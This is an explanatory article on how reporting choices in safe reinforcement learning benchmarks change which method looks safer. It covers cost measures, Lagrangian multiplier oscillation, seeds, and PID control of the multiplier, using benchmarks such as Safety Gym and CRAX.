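# Choosing when to stop training and report results in stochastic safety benchmarks

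## What a safety benchmark measures and where the randomness comes from

A safety benchmark in reinforcement learning is a set of simulated tasks in which researchers train an agent and record how well it does the task and how often it does something unsafe. Chance affects every stage. Obstacles change position between attempts, the agent tries actions at random in order to learn, and two training runs of the same method with the same settings produce different agents. A published safety figure is therefore one outcome of a random process. It also depends on how long the researchers train the agent, which version they test and how they average the results. These decisions can change which of two methods looks safer.

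In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each *environment step*, the agent takes an action based on its current observation (for a simulated robot, its own velocity and the distances to nearby objects), then receives a new observation and a numerical reward. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from reset to end, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Most of the methods discussed here repeat a cycle, called an *epoch*, of collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and then updating the policy from that batch. A *training run* is one complete training from a fresh start, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved during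 the run.

### The constrained problem

A designer could put safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each unsafe act. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this. Nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want: if it is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does nothing to guarantee safety during training, even when the policy at the end is safe. They propose a second number, the *cost*, which the benchmark keeps apart from the reward and which the designer limits:

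$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, 𝔼 is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and d is the *cost limit*. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost per episode is at most d. The usual name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process.

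The limit applies to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. With d = 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 240 in the tenth has an average of 24 and counts as safe. Staying well below the limit earns no credit, so if one policy averages 5 and another 24, the one with the higher return ranks first. The limit also constrains only a single policy, so earlier policies in training may exceed it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives a stricter version in which every policy from the first update to the last must respect the limit.

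### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 as a common set of tasks for this problem. A robot moves around an arena inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator. There are three robots: Point, which turns and slides on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joint controls. The robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. It should also avoid hazards (circles on the ground that it can pass through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. Each combination of robot and task comes at two densities of obstacles, which makes 18 environments. Nine more environments contain nothing unsafe and are for debugging.

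The cost is 1 for each step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, no matter how many objects it touches at once. A robot that sits in a hazard for 40 steps therefore gets the same total cost as one that touches a different vase on each of 40 steps. Some contacts add no cost, such as hitting the vase in the easier version of the goal task.

The program generates a new random layout at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise one safe route. A frozen policy, one that no longer learns, therefore gets a different cost each time it runs.

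In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of d = 25, so a policy passes if on average no more than 2.5% of its steps are unsafe. Safety Gym leaves the limit to whoever designs the experiment, but 25 has become a common default. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 epochs of 30 episodes each. They trained Doggo, which has to learn to walk first, for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000. Each method had three training runs per environment.

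Several later benchmarks follow the same design. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) has 16 environments built on the free PyBullet engine and measures safety only at the end of training, with the agent's random exploration switched off. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces a software component that was no longer supported and adds robots, camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs both simulation and learning on the graphics processor (GPU), which speeds up training by up to 200 times, and offers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

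Costs from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, even when both set the limit at 25. In some CRAX tasks, the cost grows with how far a foot lands inside a hazard, so a cost of 25 doesn't necessarily mean 25 unsafe steps. Papers also differ in whether they discount costs, which gives later steps less weight. Ji and colleagues write the constraint with a discount factor, Ray and colleagues use the plain sum, and Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint with a discount but report the plain sum. A robot that is unsafe on 2.5% of 1,000 steps, spread evenly, has a plain cost of 25, but its cost is about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99.

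### PPO-Lagrangian

The method that appears in almost every comparison is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, is a widely used algorithm that restrains how far each update can move the policy. It ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable weight on cost, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and trains the policy to maximise return minus λ times cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. After each batch the algorithm resets the price:

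$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Ĵ_C is the average episode cost measured in the latest batch, and η is a step size the researcher picks. λ rises when the measured cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, though never below zero.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.01 and d is 25. The first batch has an average cost of 75, so λ rises to 0.5. Stooke and colleagues scale the update so that reward has weight 1/(1+λ) and cost has weight λ/(1+λ), which are now two thirds and one third. In the next batch the average cost falls to 65, but λ still rises to 0.9, and it will keep rising until the cost drops below 25. Because of this lag, the cost tends to swing around the limit instead of settling on it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this weakness as broadly recognised.

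Ĵ_C is also an estimate, based on about 30 episodes in the Point and Car experiments. A batch with unusually crowded layouts raises λ just as a worse policy would.

Still, the method does reduce cost. Across the 18 constrained environments, Ray and colleagues found that its average excess over the limit was 2.6% of plain PPO's. Reducing cost also reduced the return, to 24% of plain PPO's.

### Sources of randomness

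A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generators. Researchers also use the word for a training run, so "three seeds" usually means three runs of the same method that differ only in that number. Several things vary from one run to the next:

- The network's starting weights are random.
- During training the policy gives probabilities for actions rather than one fixed action, and the agent samples from them. This is exploration, and it determines which situations the agent ever gets to learn from.
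- Each episode has a freshly drawn layout.
- Many algorithms learn from random subsets of the collected data (minibatches), so the order of learning varies too.
- The test at the end uses a finite sample of episodes. If a policy's cost has a standard deviation of 30 from one episode to the next, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. Over 128 episodes, the number that Tomilin and colleagues use, it is about 2.7.
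- The simulator and the hardware introduce small numerical differences, and a seed does not control these.

In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) measured several of these effects separately. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm for learning video games, in which they could fix every source of randomness. They then let one source vary at a time and trained five agents under each condition, for 20 million steps, on the Atari game Breakout.

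| Source of chance left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 17% |
| Game environment | 29.0 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 44% |

With five agents per row, the order of the rows is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish, for example, that starting weights matter more than exploration. The environment row also uses a harder game, in which the agent's previous action repeats a quarter of the time. All the percentages are for game scores, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for cost in Safety Gym. But the mechanism does carry over. A slightly different policy collects slightly different experience, the next update starts from that experience, and the policies diverge further. In every condition that kept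 some randomness, the spread between agents grew during training.

The five agents in the GPU row had identical seeds for everything, yet their scores still spread by 12%. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added, and a GPU working in parallel does not always add them in the same order. The machine-learning library PyTorch has a setting that forces a fixed order for many operations, though it often slows the program. The setting works only within one set-up, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between ordinary processors and GPUs, even with identical seeds. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their fully deterministic program on two machines, each machine repeated its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed.

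Physics simulators have the same problem. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, the simulator is deterministic, but in many physical systems tiny differences grow exponentially and soon lead to different trajectories. MuJoCo's exact behaviour also changes slightly between versions, according to the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard library of environments. For a GPU-based simulator, Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* guarantees identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and software version, but states that results may differ across hardware. It gives no guarantee for scenes with cloth or other soft bodies.

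Publishing the seeds is good practice, but others can repeat a run exactly only with matching hardware and software. Published seeds also do not make a result more typical of the method, because three runs are still a sample of three. Giving two competing methods the same seeds removes less luck from the comparison than one might hope, because once their policies differ, the agents go to different places and the same random numbers no longer give them the same experience.

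### From a curve to a number

Suppose a hypothetical PPO-Lagrangian run lasts 10 million steps, with a limit of 25 on the average episode cost. The cost starts at 60, drops below the limit after 2 million steps and reaches 12 at 3 million. It climbs back to 38 at 5 million, falls to 18 at 7 million, rises to 31 at 9 million and ends at 24. These figures are invented, but Stooke and colleagues plot real cost curves that swing like this. A rival method stays at 27 for the second half of its training. The rival looks safer at 9 million steps, but at 10 million only the PPO-Lagrangian policy is under the limit.

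To reduce such curves to a single figure for each method, the researcher has to choose a measure of violation, a training length, a checkpoint, a way of smoothing the curve, a number of seeds and a statistical test. Together, these choices form a *reporting rule*. A *reversal* occurs when changing only the reporting rule changes which of the two methods looks safer, as happens here between 9 and 10 million steps.

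## Choosing the measure of constraint violation

A safety measure can describe either the final policy or the training process. If a team trains in a simulator and then installs the final policy on a robot, collisions during training harm nobody, so only the final policy matters. If a team trains on the physical robot, every collision during training matters too. Ray and colleagues expected training in the real world to become more common, because good simulators are hard to build for problems that involve people. The two teams need different measures, which can rank the same two methods in opposite order.

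### Is the final policy safe?

The usual measure is the mean episode cost of the final policy. The researcher runs N test episodes, adds up the cost C_i of each one and takes the average:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

The policy passes if this average is no higher than the cost limit d. That is the same constraint that most methods train against, but an average leaves out how the cost is spread over episodes. The *violation rate* is the share of test episodes whose cost exceeds the limit:

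$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$$

The bracket equals 1 for an episode over the limit and 0 otherwise.

A policy can meet the average constraint exactly and still have a high violation rate. If the limit is 25 and episode costs are spread evenly around an average of 25, half of the episodes exceed the limit. The violation rate also ignores how far over the limit an episode goes. If one policy exceeds the limit by 40 in 10% of episodes and another exceeds it by 10 in 40% of episodes, both have an average excess cost of 4 per episode, but the second has four times the violation rate. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examine both how often and by how much each method exceeds its cost budget when they test agents that adapt to new tasks without further training.

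A third option is to average only the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy and took the mean cost of the ten with the highest cost, a measure known as conditional value at risk. On PointGoal1, the easier goal task for the Point robot, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) met the limit of 25 with a mean cost of 19, while three other methods exceeded it with means between 47 and 52. In the worst tenth of episodes, though, CPO's mean cost was 139, slightly above the other three methods' 110 to 134. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the order in the tail is uncertain, but CPO's tail cost was clearly far above the limit.

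The term "violation rate" has no fixed meaning, so readers should check how each paper defines it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts training episodes instead of test episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts any test episode with at least one violation. A policy that touches one hazard per episode, at a cost of 1, would have a violation rate of 100% under that definition and 0% under the definition above with d = 25.

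### Was the training safe?

The *cost rate* is all the cost of a training run divided by all its environment steps:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m$$

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over a training run divided by the number of steps, alongside the final policy's return and mean episode cost. They call this choice "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and unlike total cost, the cost rate allows some comparison between runs of different length. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average episode cost over all of training, which can be compared with the limit. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a run stays within the limit on average if its cost rate is at most 0.025. They also argue that equal amounts of cost usually mean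 equal amounts of risk, so a measure should count all cost, not only the part above the limit.

The cost rate has two acknowledged flaws. A very long run can average away harm done early in training. The cost rate is also the same for a steady run and a wildly oscillating one with the same average. For example, a run that alternates between epochs with an average episode cost of 0 and epochs with an average of 50 has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as a run that stays at 25 throughout.

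Whether to count cost below the limit is the main point of dispute, and the Safety Gym paper also contains an argument against doing so. In defending limits in general, Ray and colleagues write that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. If the limit marks that point, only the excess matters. The *cumulative violation* counts only the excess:

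$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\ J_k - d)$$

K is the number of epochs and J_k is the average episode cost in epoch k. Dividing by d turns the result into a fraction of the limit, as Tomilin and colleagues do in CRAX. The steady run above scores 0 and the alternating run scores 0.5. Stooke and colleagues used an earlier version that adds up the excess without dividing by K, so it never decreases during training.

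Theoretical work on constrained learning draws the same distinction. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, compare two totals over a sequence of policies π_1 to π_K. Written in terms of cost, they are

$$\text{weak} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

where J_C(π_k) is the expected episode cost of the k-th policy. In the weak total, a very safe episode offsets an unsafe one, so a learner can score zero while being unsafe every second episode. Müller and colleagues object that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the one before. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise calls the strong total much more reasonable, since a learner can keep the weak one low with policies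 that stay far below the limit.

This objection applies to the cost rate because, with episodes of fixed length, multiplying the cost rate by the episode length and subtracting d gives the weak total per episode. The objection matters in practice because the cost under Lagrangian methods tends to swing above and below the limit.

The cumulative violation counts noise as constraint violation. Suppose a policy's true average cost is exactly 25, and each epoch's estimate has a standard error of 5.5, as in the earlier example with 30 episodes. Estimates above 25 add to the total, while those below add nothing. The policy then shows an average excess of about 2.2, or 0.09 of the limit, although it never broke the constraint. These errors cancel out in the cost rate. Small differences in cumulative violation between methods that stay near the limit therefore mean little, especially if the methods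 used different batch sizes.

### How long each violation lasts

Neither measure takes account of the order of unsafe steps. Forty steps in one hazard still count the same as 40 separate touches of a vase. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates the two. For each training episode τ, they find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, m_τ, and divide it by the episode length l_τ. They take the largest value in each batch D of episodes and average over batches:

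$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big]$$

EMCC (expected maximum consecutive cost steps) is the expected length of the longest unbroken run of cost steps, divided by the episode length. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a single 40-step stay in the hazard scores 0.04, while separate one-step touches score 0.001. Eckel and colleagues compute EMCC separately for each third of training, and in their results they average only the highest tenth of the batch values.

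In one of their tests, an agent tries to get close to a target inside a forbidden circle. CPO had the same cost rate, 0.11, as WCSAC, a method that constrains the worst episodes. In the last third of training, CPO's longest violations took up 20% of an episode and WCSAC's took up 50%. Yet the mean cost of CPO's final policy was 8.3, over that task's limit of 5, while WCSAC's was almost zero.

On a second task, SafetyPointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but much shorter violations in the last third (0.21 against 0.58). Both methods use a Lagrange multiplier but with different learning algorithms. This comparison is less reliable because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the largest of 20 values tends to exceed a single value. CPO's lower score in the comparison with WCSAC is more convincing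 because CPO had the larger batches (ten episodes against one), which worked against it. All these results come from three seeds.

A low EMCC doesn't mean that a policy is safe. In an easier version of the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took a short path straight through the forbidden zone. Its final policy had a cost of 9.4, above the limit of 5.

Dividing by episode length helps when episodes can end early. Suppose a one-legged robot falls over after 60 steps, 20 of them unsafe. Its episode cost is 20, which is within a limit of 25, even though a third of its steps were unsafe. Eckel and colleagues saw this in a hopping task, where TRPO-Lagrangian's episode cost looked low early in training partly because its episodes were short.

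### One comparison under several measures

Suppose two methods train for the same number of steps with a cost limit of d = 25. Method A has an average episode cost of 100 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards, while method B has an average of 30 throughout. Over all of training, A's average cost is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. A exceeds the limit by 75 for a fifth of training, which averages to 15 over the full run, or 0.6 of the limit. B always exceeds it by 5, or 0.2 of the limit.

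| Measure | Method A | Method B | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost of the final policy | 20 | 30 | A |
| Average episode cost over training | 36 | 30 | B |
| Cost rate (episodes of 1,000 steps) | 0.036 | 0.030 | B |
| Cumulative violation | 0.6 | 0.2 | B |
| Share of epochs over the limit | 20% | 100% | A |
| The same share, without the first 30% of training | 0% | 100% | A |

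The last row follows the "violation frequency" in *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a new training method. This measure starts counting only after 30% of the training budget, and all of A's harm occurs before then. It is useful for checking whether violations persist later in training, but it leaves out the early period, when an untrained agent is often most dangerous.

For the team with a simulator, A is the better choice, and B is unacceptable because it never produced a safe policy. For the team with a physical robot, damage during training also matters, and A did more of it than B. That team needs separate figures for that damage and for the safety of the resulting policy, because a single combined score would hide the tradeoff between them.

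### Violations during training in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues found similar disagreements in real training runs. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds per task, and analysed the training curves of four methods on the eight tasks of Level 1, the easiest level. The four were PPO-Lagrangian; PPOPID, Stooke and colleagues' modification of PPO-Lagrangian to damp the swings in cost; P3O, which raises a penalty on cost while the policy is over the limit; and FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy while bounding its expected cost.

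Next to cumulative violation, they report *reward efficiency*, a measure of how early a method reaches high returns:

$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{1}{R^{*}\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} R(t)\,dt$$

R(t) is the return after t steps, T_0 and T_1 are the start and end of training, and R* is the best final return among the compared methods on that task. A method that held the best final return from the first step would score 1. The score is relative to R*, so adding a method with a higher final return lowers the other methods' scores.

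P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian at 0.51 and PPOPID at 0.48. Tomilin and colleagues also report that it had the most cumulative violation on every Level 1 task except Point Circle. On two of those tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, no method exceeded the limit, so P3O must have tied with the others at zero. Reward efficiency gives full credit for reward earned while over the limit, so part of P3O's apparent speed may come from the behaviour that caused its violations.

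The clearest case is Humanoid Velocity, in which a two-legged robot must run without breaking a speed limit. During training, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. All four methods ended within the cost limit, with final costs between 3.1 and 19.3, so a table of final costs would make all four look safe.

PPOPID violated less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated. The two finished with similar results, so the benefit of damping the swings appears mainly in measures taken during training.

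### Pass or fail

Researchers also need a rule for combining cost with return. Ray and colleagues rank every agent over the cost limit below every agent within it, regardless of return. When two agents within the limit have trained equally long, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the second measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

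This follows from the constrained problem, in which a policy over the limit is not a valid solution. But it turns a tiny difference in cost into a difference of rank. CRAX calls a policy safe only if its cost is below 25 and awards a "win" on each task to the safe method with the highest reward. These are some of its results for Point Goal at Level 1:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
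| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | No |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | Yes |
| Plain PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | No |

FOCOPS earned 8% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian but lost the win because of a cost difference of 0.2. FOCOPS gets the same mark as plain PPO, whose cost is four times the limit. The win matters to the overall result because PPO-Lagrangian has only two wins across all 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

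A difference of 0.2 is too small to measure here. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, as assumed earlier, ten seeds with 128 test episodes each give a standard error of about 1.2 for the difference between two methods, before counting variation between seeds. In a separate CRAX experiment with three seeds and 300 million steps, FOCOPS with the same settings had a cost of 24.8 and would have passed.

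Such near-ties are common because a Lagrange multiplier pulls the cost towards the limit from both sides. Where reward and safety conflict, a well-functioning method therefore ends up close to the limit of 25, and chance determines whether its measured cost falls above or below it. Ray and colleagues are more lenient with scores averaged over several environments, where they accept an excess "within noise of zero". Publishing the size of the excess and its uncertainty alongside the pass or fail lets readers distinguish a cost of 25.1 from one of 100.4.

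### Cost and task progress

An agent that stands still in an empty part of the arena has a cost of zero. Under the dominance rule, no agent with any cost can beat it, however well that agent does the task. Any measure of violation therefore needs to be paired with a measure of task progress.

On Humanoid Velocity, for example, FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods to stay within the limit throughout training, and it had the lowest final cost, 3.1 against PPO-Lagrangian's 12.0. But its reward was only 228, against PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443, so FOCOPS had barely learned to run. Similarly, in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, CPO passed with a mean cost of 19, but its return was only 2.9, while the three methods that failed had returns of about 25.

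For driving, where any collision is unacceptable, *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports how often the car completes its task (the success rate) alongside its episode cost and cost rate. Of the five methods tested in the MetaDrive simulator, the one with the lowest episode cost (3.3) had the lowest success rate (68%), and the one with the highest cost (14.2) had the highest success rate (78%). Each success rate is uncertain by 4 to 6 percentage points, so the order could be different, but the costs alone would not have shown this possible trade-off between safety and task completion.

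Return can also explain why two safety measures disagree. In the original Safety Gym results, TRPO-Lagrangian had less excess cost at the end of training than PPO-Lagrangian, while PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. Ray and colleagues also give the figures separately for each robot, as a share of plain PPO's:

| Environments | Method | Final excess cost | Cost rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
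| All 18 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.240 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.014 | 0.274 | 0.565 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.278 | 0.348 |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.022 | 0.244 | 0.374 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.004 | 0.238 | 0.373 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.019 | 0.277 | 0.054 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.021 | 0.218 | 0.000 |

With three seeds per environment, the smaller differences may be due to chance. But nearly all of PPO-Lagrangian's advantage in cost rate comes from Doggo, the four-legged robot, where PPO-Lagrangian had zero return and had not learned the task. A reader who saw only the cost rate would not know this and would take PPO-Lagrangian for the safer method to train.

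## Fixing the length of training

The final policy is the one the method has reached when the training budget runs out. If the cost curve has settled by then, a few epochs more or less make little difference. Under PPO-Lagrangian, the curve often does not settle because of how the method updates its multiplier.

### Why the cost swings around the limit

The multiplier λ is in effect a running total of past violations, so it peaks when the cost gets back down to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost far below the limit. λ falls while the cost is below the limit and is lowest when the cost climbs back to it, so the cost overshoots again. Stooke and colleagues recognise this as integral control, a correction based on accumulated error. In their plots, the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

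A linear model with two variables gives the length of the cycle. Let C be the policy's average episode cost, t the time in epochs, and λ* the multiplier at which the pull of the reward and the push of the penalty cancel out:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -a\,(\lambda - \lambda^{*}), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(C - d)$$

Here a is the amount by which the cost falls per epoch for each unit of λ above λ*, and η is the multiplier's step size, as before. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

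$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} = -a\eta\,(C - d), \qquad \text{with period } T = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{a\eta}} \text{ epochs.}$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. With η = 0.01 and a = 0.4, the period is 99 epochs, or about 3 million steps at 30,000 steps per epoch. One cycle looks like this if the cost swings by 15 and λ* is 3:

| Epoch | Cost | λ | Direction of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
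| 0 | 40 | 3.0 | At its peak |
| 25 | 25 | 5.4 | Falling fastest |
| 50 | 10 | 3.0 | At its lowest |
| 75 | 25 | 0.6 | Rising fastest |

At epochs 25 and 75 the cost is exactly at the limit, but the multiplier is far from the value that would keep it there.

Real training has some damping. Stooke and colleagues use a fuller version of the model, from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If damping removes 2% of the excess per epoch, each swing in the example is about 37% of the size of the one before. With enough damping, or a small enough η, the cost does not swing at all. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

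A larger η shortens the cycle. In the linear model, quadrupling η halves both the period and the swing that a given initial error in λ causes. Stooke and colleagues saw both effects on DoggoGoal2, the harder goal task for the four-legged robot, where the swings shrank and then vanished as they raised η. But the return was lower at the highest settings. On a related task, λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, which made the task harder to learn.

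### What a single reading is worth

If the cost follows a sine wave of 25 plus or minus 15, its final value can be anywhere from 10 to 40, depending on when training stops. It is under the limit half of the time. Values near 25 are uncommon because a sine wave spends most of its time near its turning points. The cost is below 15 or above 35 for more than half of each cycle.

Two copies of the same method, each at a random point in its cycle, differ in cost by 12 on average. If one is at its peak while the other is at its lowest, a table would show costs of 40 and 10, and stopping both runs 1.5 million steps later would swap the two figures even though the method is the same.

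Averaging over seeds removes the swing only if the runs swing at different times. All runs of a method begin with the same multiplier and η, so their early swings may well coincide, and then the average curve swings too.

Tuning η can also change where in the cycle a run ends. In the example, a run of 333 epochs contains about 3.4 cycles. Raising η by roughly a third adds half a cycle, so a run that would have ended at the peak ends at the bottom instead. A researcher who tries several values of η and keeps the one with the lowest final cost may therefore have accidentally chosen a run that ended at a low point in the cycle rather than a safer method.

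### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues keep the running total and add two terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P(\hat{J}_C - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\ \hat{J}_C - \hat{J}_{\text{prev}})\big)$$

I is the running total of the excess, which cannot go below zero, and Ĵ_prev is an earlier measurement of the cost. The researcher picks the strength K of each of the three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, whose initials give PID control its name. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost reaches the limit, so the penalty eases in time. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds only to a rising cost and can act before the cost crosses the limit. Without the integral term, the penalty would fade near the limit and the cost could settle above it.

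In the linear model, the proportional term adds friction of a·K_P. With the numbers above, K_P = 0.1 shrinks a swing of 15 to about 2 within one cycle, and K_P = 0.32 removes the swing.

The experiments support this. On DoggoGoal2, proportional control reduced most swings to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, while the return stayed fairly high up to about 0.1. The exact stopping point therefore mattered less across a thousandfold range of K_I. Stooke and colleagues also found that multiplying all rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the controller's settings by 10. Under the linear model, this makes the cycle about three times as long, so the scale of the reward can change where in the cycle a run ends. They removed most of this dependence by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's.

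A case study in the documentation of OmniSafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, supports the same conclusion. It covers four tasks with 10 million steps and five seeds each. PPO-Lagrangian had large swings and extreme violations, and the PID version markedly reduced the extremes. However, the plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could hide some of the worst violations.

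Damping the updates with PID control makes the last cost reading more representative of the readings around it, but does not guarantee that it is lower or that it is below 25. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOPID's final cost was under the limit in 79% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, compared with 96% for plain PPO-Lagrangian. PPOPID was less cautious and earned slightly more reward. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* criticizes PID control for adding settings to tune, lacking theoretical guarantees and often doing no better than the ordinary update.

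The oscillation also depends on having a positive limit. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), which describes a method for tasks where any violation is unacceptable, sets the limit to zero for all the methods it compares. The cost can never be below zero, so the ordinary multiplier can only rise. Longer training therefore keeps increasing the penalty, and the policy may become too cautious to do the task.

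### Why theory often covers the average policy

A method can swing like this forever and still satisfy a convergence theorem, because many theorems concern the average of all the policies and not the last one. The update rule for λ shows why. Each update adds at least η(J_k − d) to λ, where J_k is the average cost in epoch k. It adds more only when the floor at zero cuts a decrease short. Adding up K updates and rearranging gives

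$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k - d)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training goes on. If η = 0.01 and λ has risen from 0 to 3, the average excess is at most 0.9 after 333 epochs and 0.09 after 3,333. The bound limits only the average, so the last policy may have a cost of 40 if earlier policies had costs low enough to offset it.

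The theorems turn this average into a *mixture policy*, which a user could in principle run by picking one of the saved policies at random each time. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result, which is that the mixture's return comes within a small error ε of the best possible and it breaks the constraint by at most ε. The paper calls such policies impractical. The user has to store every policy from training, and the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. If half of the saved policies have a cost of 10 and half a cost of 40, the mixture meets a limit of 25, but on any given day the robot may run a policy with a cost of 40. In practice people deploy the final policy, to which the guarantee does not apply.

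Newer work proves *last-iterate* convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the best safe policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding et al., 2023) presents two such methods. One adds regularisation terms, which penalise extreme values. The other is "optimistic", meaning that it corrects each update with a prediction of the next one.

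In the linear model, regularisation damps the swings but leaves a steady error. If λ decays by 2% per epoch, each swing shrinks to about 37% of the last. But a multiplier of 3 then loses 0.06 per epoch, which only a steady excess of 6 can replace (0.01 × 6 = 0.06), so the cost settles at 31 instead of 25. Slower decay leaves a smaller error but takes longer to damp the swings.

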